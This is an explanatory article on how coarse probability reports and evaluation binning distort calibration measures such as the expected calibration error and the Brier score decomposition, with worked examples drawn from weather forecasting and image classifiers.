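# How coarse probability reports distort the measurement of calibration and the combining of forecasts

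## What calibration is, and what a coarse probability can lose

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) that expresses how likely an event is. Weather services issue them for rain, intelligence analysts issue them for coups and missile tests, and many machine-learning systems attach one to every prediction. Few of these numbers reach users at full precision. People round to the nearest 10%, and organisations give their staff a scale of five or seven steps or a list of approved phrases such as "likely". People who later check the forecasts against events tend to sort them into groups first, which coarsens them again.

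In all these cases, coarsening means replacing a fine-grained probability with one of a smaller number of values, ranges or words. How much harm this does depends on the quality of the original forecasts, and forecasting researchers divide that quality into calibration and resolution.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, and the same kind of match holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. No single forecast can be calibrated or miscalibrated. A dry day after a 70% forecast, for instance, should happen three times in ten.

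To check a forecaster's calibration, an analyst groups cases with the same or nearly the same stated probability, counts how often the event happened in each group, and plots that frequency against the stated probability in a reliability diagram. A calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal, apart from chance scatter. Points below the diagonal at the right-hand end usually indicate overconfidence. For example, events given a 90% chance might have happened only 75% of the time.

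The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each point weighted by the number of forecasts behind it. For N forecasts in M groups, with nₘ forecasts in group m:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × | observed frequencyₘ − mean stated probabilityₘ |

In machine learning, the "event" is usually that the model's top answer is correct, so the stated probability is the model's confidence and the observed frequency is its accuracy. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives a toy example with nine predictions of cat, dog or toad, sorted by confidence into five groups of equal width. Two predictions have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6 (mean 0.545, one right), four between 0.6 and 0.8 (mean 0.688, three right), and three above 0.8 (mean 0.867, two right). The gaps between mean confidence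 and accuracy are 0.045, 0.063 and 0.2. Their average, weighted by the number of predictions in each group, gives an ECE of 0.104.

### A calibrated forecast can be worthless

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and the local forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. But the forecast doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones, because it is the same on the morning of a storm as in the middle of a drought.

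The same trick works for any classifier. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a model that outputs 0.5 for every photograph in a collection that is half dogs and half cats. In Pavlovic's version, a model answers "cat" with 70% confidence for each of ten pictures, seven of which are of cats. Both models have a calibration error of zero. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative.

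The constant forecaster lacks resolution, which is the extent to which different reports separate cases with different true frequencies. If it rains after 80% of the "80%" forecasts and after 10% of the "10%" forecasts, the reports separate wet days from dry ones fairly well. A forecaster who always gives the same report has a resolution of zero, whatever that report is.

### The Brier score and its parts

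A measure that takes in both qualities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the events happen.

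One line of algebra does most of the work from here on. Suppose the event happens with true frequency q among the cases where a forecaster states p. The expected score on those cases is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right depends only on how unpredictable those cases are. The second is the squared distance between the stated probability and the true one, which is zero when p equals q. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

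Now sum over all the different values the forecaster uses. Let wₖ be the share of forecasts with stated value pₖ, let qₖ be the frequency of the event among them, and let b be the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Averaging the line above gives a calibration part, Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)², and a remainder, Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ), which is the variance of the outcomes within each group. According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026), this two-part split is the older one and goes back to the meteorologist Sanders. The remainder divides further, because the variance within groups equals the total variance less the variance between groups:

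Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The three terms are calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster. Meteorologists call calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a reliability of zero is perfect.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example of how the parts can vary separately. Rainy and dry days strictly alternate. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day, and a third says 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones.

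| Forecasts used | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the third forecaster is miscalibrated, but those forecasts are more useful for planning a picnic than the constant 50%. Foster and Hart think of forecasting as two jobs, sorting the days into bins and putting a label on each bin. The 75/25 forecaster sorts the days perfectly but labels the bins badly. Bad labels are easy to correct using past outcomes. It always rained after a forecast of "75%", so "75%" can be read as 100% in future. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this correction to define calibration error and resolution. Calibration error is how much the Brier score drops when each forecast is replaced by its recalibrated value, and resolution is how much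 lower the Brier score of the recalibrated forecasts is than that of a constant forecast of the base rate.

Poor sorting cannot be corrected this way. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can, in principle, always enforce calibration but cannot improve resolution. People show the same difference. In an experiment from November 2026, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. A third of them practised alongside an AI model that gave cautious probabilities, and their calibration error then fell from about 0.063 to 0.041 in a test without the model. Their resolution rose by 0.010, which was not credibly more than in the other two groups, so they had learned to be less certain in general but not which cells to be less certain about.

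### Coarse reports and coarse analysis

A probability can become coarse when a forecaster reports it. For example, a forecaster may privately put three events at 63%, 68% and 74% but write "likely" next to all of them, or tick 75% for all three on a form that offers only 25%, 50% and 75%. The report scale is the set of values or words that a forecaster may use, or does use. Classifiers can also have a coarse report scale. Kumar and colleagues describe histogram binning, a way of recalibrating a classifier that replaces every output in a range with a single number. Afterwards, a model that could output any value between 0 and 1 has a report scale of perhaps ten or a hundred values.

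Coarsening can also happen in the analysis. A classifier may output 0.8312 only once, so an analyst has to pool it with nearby forecasts to get a frequency to compare it with. The ranges the analyst chooses for pooling are called evaluation bins. They may cover equal stretches of the probability scale (equal-width bins) or hold equal numbers of forecasts (equal-mass bins).

Both operations put 0.63, 0.68 and 0.74 into one box, but only evaluation bins leave the raw forecasts on file, so an analyst who distrusts the result can discard the bins and start again. For Pavlovic's nine classifications, the ECE is 0.104 with five bins. With ten bins, it is 0.176 if a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes into the lower of its two neighbouring bins, and 0.236 if it goes into the upper one. Nine cases are too few for any of these figures to be reliable, but an analyst with the raw forecasts can compute all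 three and see how little they agree. Bins can also hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, and finer bins can reveal it.

This assumes that somebody kept the raw forecasts. If a research group deletes them and publishes only a reliability diagram with ten points, everyone else has to treat the group's evaluation bins as the scale on which the forecasts were reported.

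The distinction also matters for the decomposition above, which holds exactly only if the forecasts in each group are identical. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, tested it on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The true Brier score was 0.19. When they sorted the forecasts into a small number of equal-width bins and combined calibration error, resolution and uncertainty with the usual three-part formula, the result was up to 25% too high. The formula left out the information about the sea contained in the differences between forecasts in the same bin. Adding two more terms corrects the error. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the inflated figure is also the score users would get if the forecasters issued only the bin averages.

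### The price of one value per category

For a calibrated forecaster, the size of that loss follows from the line of algebra above. Take the cases where the forecaster's own probability is p. Because the forecaster is calibrated, the event happens in a fraction p of them, and the expected score from reporting p is p(1 − p). If the forecaster instead reports v, the scale's single value for the whole category, the expected score becomes p(1 − p) + (p − v)², so the loss on those cases is (p − v)².

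A category contains many different values of p. Write m for their mean. Averaging (p − v)² over the category gives

cost = variance of p within the category + (m − v)²

The first part, the variance of the forecasts within a category, is lost resolution. The second, the squared distance between m and v, is calibration error, because events in a category whose forecasts average m happen with frequency m but were reported at v. Suppose a forecaster has equal numbers of events at 60%, 70% and 80% and reports all of them as 75%. The variance is 0.0067 and the squared distance between 70% and 75% is 0.0025, so the total loss is 0.0092. Reporting 70% instead would remove the 0.0025, but any single report for all three groups would leave the 0.0067.

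The observed frequency in a bin is the best single forecast for it under the Brier score. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that this holds for every proper scoring rule. They also prove that merging bins never improves the best score achievable with one forecast per bin, though it can leave that score unchanged, for instance when the merged bins have the same observed frequency.

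If a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Brier score before any coarsening is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or about 0.1667. Suppose the forecaster then divides the range into categories of equal width w and reports the midpoint of each. The midpoint is also the mean of the probabilities in the category, so there is no calibration error, and the Brier score rises only by the variance within a category, which is w²/12.

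| Categories | Width | Cost (w²/12) | New Brier score | Rise in score | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0208 | 0.1875 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.0093 | 0.1759 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.0017 | 0.1684 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The top row again shows the constant forecaster, who reports 50% for everything. Every row has a calibration error of zero, so someone who checked only calibration would rate all four scales equally.

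Because the cost goes with the square of the width, the first few categories buy most of the accuracy, and seven equal ones are nearly as good as a continuous scale. This depends on their being equal. Around 2007, as Stephenson and colleagues report, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issued seasonal temperature probabilities in seven categories of unequal width. Five of them spanned ten percentage points each, one ran from 20% to 40%, and the highest took in everything above 70%. For evenly spread forecasts that scale would cost 0.0033, twice as much as seven equal categories and exactly as much as five. Two thirds of the cost comes from the wide category at the top. (The Centre's forecasts were probably not evenly spread. They gave the chance of an outcome with a long-run frequency of one third, and seasonal forecasts seldom stray very far from that, so few of them may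 have landed above 0.7.)

The label on a category can matter more than the category's width. With two categories correctly labeled 25% and 75%, the loss is 0.0208. If the reader takes the two reports to mean 10% and 90%, the loss in each category rises by 0.15² = 0.0225, and the total more than doubles. This is a serious worry when the report is a word and the reader has to supply the number. A record of outcomes can correct the loss from wrong labels, but not the loss from width.

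Real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated, so measuring the effect of coarsening on their scores requires a more general formula. The two extra terms that Stephenson and colleagues derived imply that replacing forecasts with their category mean worsens the score by twice the covariance of forecasts and outcomes within the category, minus the variance of the forecasts there. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance equals the variance, and the formula reduces to the one above. For a forecaster whose fine distinctions are pure noise, the covariance is zero and coarsening improves the score. Coarsening leaves the score unchanged when a ten-point difference in stated probability goes with a five-point difference in frequency. Stephenson and colleagues left open whether binning always worsens the score, but their formula implies that it does not. Data are therefore needed to show whether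 people's fine distinctions carry information, and researchers who rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts did find a loss of accuracy.

The loss in Brier score from coarse reporting is also an average over many possible uses of a forecast, and a particular user may fare much better or worse. For example, if acting gains a user 1 − t when an event happens and loses t when it does not, acting is worthwhile whenever the event's probability exceeds t. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* uses this payoff for clinicians deciding whether to intervene. The value of a set of calibrated forecasts is then the average amount by which they exceed t, counting those below t as zero. For the evenly spread forecaster with two categories, the coarse reports are worth 0.125 at a threshold of 50%, the same as the full forecasts, because the threshold falls on the boundary between the categories. At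 25% they are worth 0.250, against 0.281 for the full forecasts. At 75% the full forecasts are worth 0.031 and the coarse ones nothing, because the highest available report is 75%, which does not exceed the threshold. The scale's Brier score is the same whatever the user's threshold, so it does not reflect these differences.

### Why nothing brings the distinctions back

Suppose a forecaster privately assigned 60% to a hundred events and 80% to another hundred, but reported "likely" for all two hundred. If 60 events in the first group and 80 in the second happened, then "likely" events happened 70% of the time, and translating "likely" as 70% gives the best score this record allows. But any procedure that works from the reports alone must give all two hundred events the same probability, so it cannot recover the distinction the forecaster made between the two groups.

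Neither more data of the same kind nor a cleverer method will help. With twenty thousand events instead of two hundred, the statistician would know to a fraction of a percentage point that "likely" means 70%, but still could not tell the sixties from the eighties. Foster and Hart's proof covers every possible relabelling of the bins, and none gives a lower Brier score than labelling each bin with its observed frequency. In their framework the labels need not even be numbers. If a forecaster sorted days into "red" and "blue", one could still use the record of outcomes to turn the colours into calibrated probabilities. If the forecaster had called every day "red", the same method would also give a calibrated forecast, but it would be the base rate every day, with no resolution.

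A reader can separate the events again with information from elsewhere, such as the forecaster's private notes, a second forecaster's opinion, or some feature of the events. But someone then has to gather that information to recover a distinction the forecaster already had when writing "likely".

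## An image classifier whose measured error grew with the number of bins

In 2019 Kumar and colleagues measured the calibration of VGG16, a neural network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet. Its top answer was right 64.3% of the time. They split 50,000 images into three sets. They used the first 20,000 for Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's raw confidence into a better calibrated one. They used the next 5,000 to set the edges of equal-mass bins. On the last 25,000 they compared confidence with accuracy in each bin. They computed 90% confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the images, with repeats).

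With 15 bins, a number taken from earlier work, the measured calibration error was about 0.02. With more bins it was at least twice as high, although the network, the images and the confidences had not changed.

These figures are a root-mean-square version of the ECE, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end. Kumar and colleagues repeated the measurement with the ordinary ECE, and with equal-width bins, and on ImageNet the error again rose with the number of bins. The ECE results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, were inconclusive. They had only 8,000 test images there, and a network with 93.1% accuracy, so there was less miscalibration to find and more noise around it. (Noise by itself also pushes measured error up as bins get smaller, so a rising curve is not conclusive proof of hidden miscalibration.)

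### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a forecaster gives half of all events a 62% chance and the other half a 78% chance. The 62% events happen 78% of the time, and the 78% events happen 62% of the time. Every forecast is off by 0.16, so the true ECE is 0.16. An analyst who uses one bin from 0.6 to 0.8 finds that the mean forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.70, and reports an error of zero. With two bins split at 0.7, the analyst would measure the full 0.16.

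The errors cancel completely only because the two groups are equally large. If three quarters of the forecasts were 62%, the mean forecast would be 0.66 and the frequency 0.74, and the error measured in the single bin would be half the true error.

This forecaster gives the higher probability to the less likely events, but a single bin can also hide milder errors. If the 62% events happen 66% of the time and the 78% events happen 74% of the time, the forecaster has the order right but is slightly too extreme. The true ECE is 0.04, and the single bin again shows zero.

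### Why the binned error cannot exceed the true error

With unlimited data, binning can make the measured ECE lower than the true ECE but never higher. If q(s) is the frequency of the event among cases with stated probability s, the gap between the two is r(s) = q(s) − s. The true ECE is the average of |r(s)| over all cases.

Now take a bin j that holds a share wⱼ of the cases, and write avgⱼ for an average over that bin. The analyst compares the bin's average outcome, which is avgⱼ(q), with its average stated probability, avgⱼ(s). The difference between them is avgⱼ(r), because r is q minus s in every case. So the two errors are

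binned ECE = Σⱼ wⱼ × | avgⱼ(r) |

true ECE = Σⱼ wⱼ × avgⱼ( |r| )

Binned ECE and true ECE differ only in whether the averaging comes before or after the absolute value. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function, such as the absolute value or the square, is never larger at an average than the average of its values, so |avgⱼ(r)| ≤ avgⱼ(|r|) in every bin. Multiplying by wⱼ and summing over the bins gives binned ECE ≤ true ECE.

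By the same argument, splitting existing bins into smaller ones can raise the measured error but cannot lower it. Moving from 10 equal-width bins to 15 may lower it, because some of the old edges disappear and the argument no longer applies.

When the error is measured with squares instead of absolute values, binning hides exactly the variance of the gap r within the bins, because the average of r² in a bin exceeds the square of the average r by that variance. If the true root-mean-square error on ImageNet was at least 0.04, its square was at least 0.0016. The measurement with 15 bins found 0.0004 of that, so it missed at least three quarters of the squared error.

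Binning doesn't reduce the ordinary ECE when all the gaps between confidence and accuracy in a bin have the same sign. A few bins are therefore enough to detect that a classifier is overconfident everywhere. But recalibration removes this kind of error. A fitted curve with two parameters corrects the general level and slope, and the remaining errors probably alternate in sign, so they can easily cancel within wide bins.

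### Miscalibration that no fixed bins detect

Kumar and colleagues show that for any bins chosen in advance and any continuous one-to-one scoring function, some distribution of cases gives a binned calibration error of 0 and a true calibration error of at least 0.49.

In this example, all the classifier's outputs lie within 0.01 of 0.5. Suppose for simplicity that they fall into one bin, with a mean of 0.5. The event always happens when the output is in the lower half of the range and never when it is in the upper half. The bin's average outcome and average forecast are both 0.5, so the measured error is zero. But the true frequency at every output is either 0 or 1, at least 0.49 away from the classifier's forecast. If several bins share the range, the same pattern can be repeated inside each one. An analyst who knew about the pattern could detect it with finer bins, but another distribution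 would go undetected even with those.

Gopalan and Hu (2025) discuss a smaller example in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. There are two equally common kinds of case. The event never happens in the first kind and always happens in the second. A forecaster who gives both kinds 50% has an ECE of zero, while one who gives the first kind 49.9% and the second 50.1% has a true ECE of 0.499. With, say, 15 equal-width bins, the second forecaster's two forecasts both land in the middle bin, and the measured error is zero. With 16 bins, 50% is a bin edge, so the two forecasts land in different bins and the measured error is 0.499.

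Rating the second forecaster so much worse seems harsh, since the two Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.249 and the second forecaster separates the cases perfectly. Gopalan and Hu conclude that the ECE itself is at fault, because a change in the third decimal of a forecast can move it by a half. They describe an alternative, smooth calibration error, which weights the gaps by a function that cannot change quickly along the probability scale, so that nearly equal forecasts count together. It is close to zero for both forecasters. On this view, the 15-bin result is the more sensible one. That seems right for someone who would act the same way on 49.9% and 50.1%, but it does not justify a bin that merges 62% with 78%.

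### Continuous outputs cannot be checked without assumptions

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states a result that rules out a general guarantee for any method of estimating calibration error, including methods that don't use bins. If a classifier's outputs fill some interval around a value c, then for any formula that estimates its mean squared calibration error from n cases, there is a distribution of cases for which the formula's average estimate is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125, which corresponds to a gap of about 35 percentage points on every forecast. The bound does not depend on n, so collecting more cases does not lower it.

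The reason is easiest to see with two imaginary worlds in which all the outputs lie very close to c.

- In the first world, every event happens with probability c, independently of the rest. The classifier is almost perfectly calibrated and its squared error is practically 0.
- In the second, each possible output has a fixed outcome. The event always happens at a randomly scattered share c of the outputs and never happens at the others. The squared error is c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c², which simplifies to c(1 − c).

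Because the outputs are continuous, each appears only once in the data, with a single outcome. In both worlds, these outcomes look like tosses of the same biased coin, so any formula gives the same answer on average. That average must be at least c(1 − c)/2 away from at least one of the values 0 and c(1 − c).

For any one distribution, some estimators still approach the true error as data accumulate, including a rank-based one that Chatterjee and Barber propose. But without further assumptions, nobody can know how many cases are enough.

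*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves a matching result about achieving calibration. A recalibration method can guarantee, for every classifier and every distribution, an error that shrinks to zero as data accumulate only if its set of outputs is at most countable. (A set is countable if its members can be listed one by one, which is impossible for the numbers between 0 and 1.) This excludes Platt scaling and the similar method of temperature scaling, which map different inputs to different outputs and so leave the classifier with as many distinct outputs as before. However much data such a method gets, any bound it guarantees with 90% probability on the distance between its output and the true frequency must be at least 0.2.

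In practice, the number of cases for each output matters more than whether the outputs are countable. A computer's outputs are always countable, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, but this doesn't help if hardly any output repeats.

### Coarsening a model so that it can be checked

All this makes a case for coarsening a model's outputs on purpose. If a model has only ten possible outputs, each occurs many times, and an analyst can check it by counting. Gupta and colleagues give a bound for this that holds for every distribution. With B outputs, N cases for a given output, and outcomes with variance V among them, the observed frequency is within

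√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N

of the true one, for all outputs at once, with probability at least 1 − α. For ten outputs, 90% confidence and the largest possible variance, this comes to 0.07 with 1,000 cases per output and 0.02 with 10,000. Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step of any calibrated prediction.

The simplest way to do this is histogram binning, which replaces every forecast in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin. It needs a lot of data because it estimates each bin's frequency separately, from outcomes that are all 0 or 1. Reducing the calibration error to ε with B bins takes a number of cases proportional to B/ε².

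Kumar and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, the scaling-binning calibrator. It has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the data, as in Platt scaling.
2. Choose bins that hold equal numbers of the curve's outputs.
3. Replace each output with the average of the curve's outputs in its bin.

The method needs fewer cases than histogram binning because its third step averages fitted values instead of outcomes. If a bin has 100 cases with fitted values spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.7, the average of the fitted values has a standard error of about 0.003, while the average of the outcomes has one of about 0.048. For B bins and an error of ε, the method needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε² + B, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 bins and an error of 0.05, that is 500 cases, compared with 40,000 for histogram binning, ignoring constants.

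In experiments with 1,000 recalibration images and 100 bins, the new method's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10 and nearly five times lower on ImageNet. But histogram binning did better with few bins in the CIFAR-10 experiments that calibrated only the top answer.

If no curve of the chosen shape fits the true frequencies, the bin averages will also be wrong, and more data will not correct them. The method guarantees only that the squared calibration error is at most about twice that of the best available curve. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, point out that for some distributions even the best curve is badly calibrated. Kumar and colleagues answer that the failure would at least be detectable. Because the final model has few outputs, an analyst can measure its error and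 try another curve.

Coarsening forecasts reduces their resolution, which Kumar and colleagues call sharpness. For calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, ten equal bins raise the Brier score by only 0.0008, or half a percent. For other distributions, they prove only that B bins with exactly equal shares of the cases raise the score by at most 2/B. With ten bins that bound is 0.2, which is too loose to be of much use.

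Equal-mass bins can hide large differences between forecasts when most forecasts are bunched together. Suppose 95% of a hospital model's risk estimates are below 0.1. The top one of ten equal-mass bins then holds the remaining 5% and an equal number of patients from below 0.1, so a patient at 0.9 gets the same risk estimate as one at 0.09. More bins would separate them, and scaling-binning makes it practical to use more. On CIFAR-10, among models with a calibration error of at most 0.02, scaling-binning's mean squared error was 9% lower than that of histogram binning.

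Using too many bins makes histogram binning overfit. With one bin per case, it fits its own data perfectly but does poorly on new cases, as van der Laan and Alaa (2025) note in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*. They extend an older method, Venn calibration, that shows how uncertain a bin's frequency is. Suppose a new case falls into a bin with nine earlier cases, six of which were positive. The method computes the bin's frequency as if the new case were negative (6/10) and again as if it were positive (7/10), and reports both numbers. One of the two is perfectly calibrated on average over repeated draws of the data, even in small samples. If the bins are too small, the two numbers are far apart, which shows the user that the data do not support a precise figure.

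### What a successful check covers

A successful calibration check on a coarsened model applies to the coarse outputs. If the developer checks a ten-value version of a classifier but shows users the original outputs, such as 0.8312, the measured error is only a lower bound on the calibration error of the outputs users see.

It also matters whether a check covers the average error or the error at each output. In an example from Gupta and Ramdas, a model outputs 0.2 for 90% of cases, where the true frequency is 0.3, and 0.8 for the other 10%, where it is 0.6. The ECE is 0.11. A guarantee that the model is within 0.1 of the true frequency for 90% of cases would be true, but anyone who acts only on high-risk cases uses only the 0.8 output, which is off by 0.2. The bound from Gupta and colleagues covers all outputs at once, so it would reflect this larger error.

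Even when a model is calibrated at every output, the guarantee covers only the average over the cases that receive each output. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated for patients in general but miscalibrated for the few who have a certain medical history. A check of ten outputs with thousands of patients each would not reveal this unless somebody repeated it within that group. These guarantees also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the ones in the check, so a good result does not carry over to different circumstances. A model can pass the check and be useless, like the town forecaster who always reports 30%.

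Guarantees can require a lot of data, though the methods often do better than the theory guarantees. Gupta and Ramdas calculated that an earlier guarantee required about 17,500 cases to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 90% probability when using ten bins. The number was so high partly because the earlier proof used separate data to place the bin edges and to estimate the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas proved that the same data can be used for both. On a credit-default dataset with 1,000 calibration cases, reusing the data raised the share of cases with a stated probability within 0.05 of the observed frequency from about 63% to 79%.

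### How smoothness helps

The second imaginary world, where neighbouring outputs have opposite outcomes, is not much like a real classifier, because training pushes a classifier to give higher scores to likelier cases. The true frequency should therefore mostly rise with the score, and this assumption alone limits how much calibration error binning can hide.

Suppose the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Within a bin, the gap r can then vary by at most the larger of the bin's width and the rise in true frequency across it. Cancellation can hide at most half of that variation, which happens when half the stated probabilities are too high and half are too low by the same amount. The bin widths add up to 1 and the rises to at most 1, so with B equal-mass bins and unlimited data, the hidden part of the ECE is at most (1/B) × ½ × (1 + 1) = 1/B.

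The limit is 0.067 for 15 bins and 0.01 for 100 bins. A measured error of 0.02 therefore could not be trusted with 15 bins, even under this assumption. Equal-width bins have no such limit, because one of them may contain nearly all the cases.

If the true frequency can go down as well as up, the number of bins needed depends on how often it changes direction. Chatterjee and Barber construct a classifier whose gap switches between +0.2 and −0.2, completing 25 cycles over the range of its outputs. Its mean squared error is 0.04, of which ten bins detect at most 0.016. More bins would detect the rest, but the analyst does not know the number of cycles beforehand. Assuming the curve is continuous does not limit the number of bins needed, since a continuous curve can oscillate arbitrarily fast.

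Kumar and colleagues object that nobody can verify smoothness from data. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, get around this by adding a small random amount to each of a classifier's outputs. The true frequency at any perturbed output is then a weighted average of the frequencies at nearby original outputs, so it cannot change abruptly, whatever the original classifier. This also coarsens the outputs, but it blurs the scale without creating bin edges. On three classification tasks, noise with a scale of 1/64 barely affected how well the classifiers ranked positive cases above negative ones.

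The approach needs a great deal of data. Ciosek and colleagues report that estimating the ECE to within 0.01 or 0.02 takes about ten million cases. A model with ten equally common outputs needs about 100,000 cases for a guarantee of 0.02 on each output, according to the bound from Gupta and colleagues.

Other researchers have dropped both the bins and the guarantee. *V-ECE* (2026) belongs to a line of work that defines calibration error as how much the best possible recalibration would reduce a forecaster's loss. The analyst fits a recalibration function to some of the data and measures how much it improves the forecasts on the rest. A clear improvement is good evidence of miscalibration. If there is none, the forecasts may be calibrated, or the fitted function may have been too simple to capture the errors.

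## A perfectly calibrated model that appears miscalibrated

With unlimited data, binning can hide miscalibration but can't exaggerate it, whereas with a few hundred forecasts the measured error is often too high. Around 2020, machine-learning researchers usually measured calibration with an ECE that had 15 equal-width bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) applied this measure to a simulated model whose true calibration error was zero.

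They fitted a smooth distribution to the confidences that ResNet-110, an image classifier, gives on CIFAR-10. They then drew 200 confidences from this distribution and randomly marked each answer right or wrong, with the probability of being right equal to the confidence. Over a million repetitions, the measured root-mean-square error, the same kind of error Kumar and colleagues measured on ImageNet, was systematically well above zero. A formula from Chatterjee and Barber gives an average squared error of about 0.005 for this set-up, which corresponds to a gap of about 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

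### Chance gaps count as error

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.5, so they all fall in one bin. The chance that exactly 50 of them happen is only about 8%. On average the count differs from 50 by about 4, so the average gap between forecast and frequency is about 0.04. The ECE ignores the sign of the gap, so 46 events and 54 events both add 0.04, and a surplus in one bin doesn't cancel a shortage in another.

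For m forecasts with true frequency q, the average chance gap is roughly 0.8 × √(q(1 − q)/m), so splitting a bin into quarters doubles the chance gap in each. The average gap is 0.024 for 100 forecasts at 0.9 and 0.08 for 25 forecasts at 0.5.

With squared errors, chance adds q(1 − q)/m to the squared gap in a bin. The bin's weight is m/n, where n is the total number of forecasts, so its contribution to the total is q(1 − q)/n, which does not depend on m. A bin with two forecasts therefore adds as much chance error as a bin with two hundred at the same probability. For a calibrated model with evenly spread forecasts and K equal-width bins, Chatterjee and Barber calculate a total of about K/(6n), provided few bins are empty. With 15 bins and 200 forecasts, that is 0.0125, or a root-mean-square gap of about 11 percentage points.

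About 93% of ResNet-110's confidences lie in the top bin, above 0.933, where q(1 − q) is tiny. The other 13 or so forecasts are scattered over the lower bins, often one or two to a bin, and they produce nearly all of the chance error. A forecast of 0.6 that is alone in its bin will show a gap of 0.4 or 0.6, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

### Why the best number of bins grows with the sample

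Using few bins hides real miscalibration, and using many adds chance error, so the measured error can be too low or too high. Suppose a forecaster's reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1 but are slightly too extreme, so that events with a stated probability s happen with frequency 0.1 + 0.8s. The true root-mean-square calibration error is 0.058. The table gives the expected measured error with equal-width bins (strictly, the square root of the expected squared error).

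| Bins | 1,000 forecasts | 8,000 forecasts | 64,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.068 | 0.059 |

The calibration error that binning hides is inversely proportional to the square of the number of bins, while the error that chance adds is proportional to the number of bins. The number of bins at which the two cancel doubles when there are eight times as many forecasts: it is about 2.6 for 1,000 forecasts, 5 for 8,000 and 10 for 64,000.

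Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive the same cube-root rule for the ordinary ECE in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. They assume that the true frequency cannot change abruptly with the stated probability. With B bins and n cases, their bound on the total error has one term that falls as 1/B and another that rises as √(B/n), and the sum is smallest when B grows as the cube root of n. This growth rate is more useful than the bound itself. With 1,000 cases and a true frequency that changes no faster than the stated probability, the bound is smallest at about 23 bins, where it guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.27 of the truth on average. At the best number of bins, the bound shrinks as one over the cube root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as much data. Assuming a smoother curve doesn't speed this up, because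 binning cannot make use of the extra smoothness.

Simulations support the direction of the rule. Roelofs and colleagues found that the least biased number of bins rose with sample size. In *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021) tried setting the number of bins to the square root of the number of cases, and concluded that this adds bins slightly too fast as the sample grows.

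The best number of bins depends on the miscalibration that the analyst is trying to measure, so none of this determines how many to use. A perfectly calibrated model has no miscalibration for wide bins to hide, so extra bins only add chance error.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

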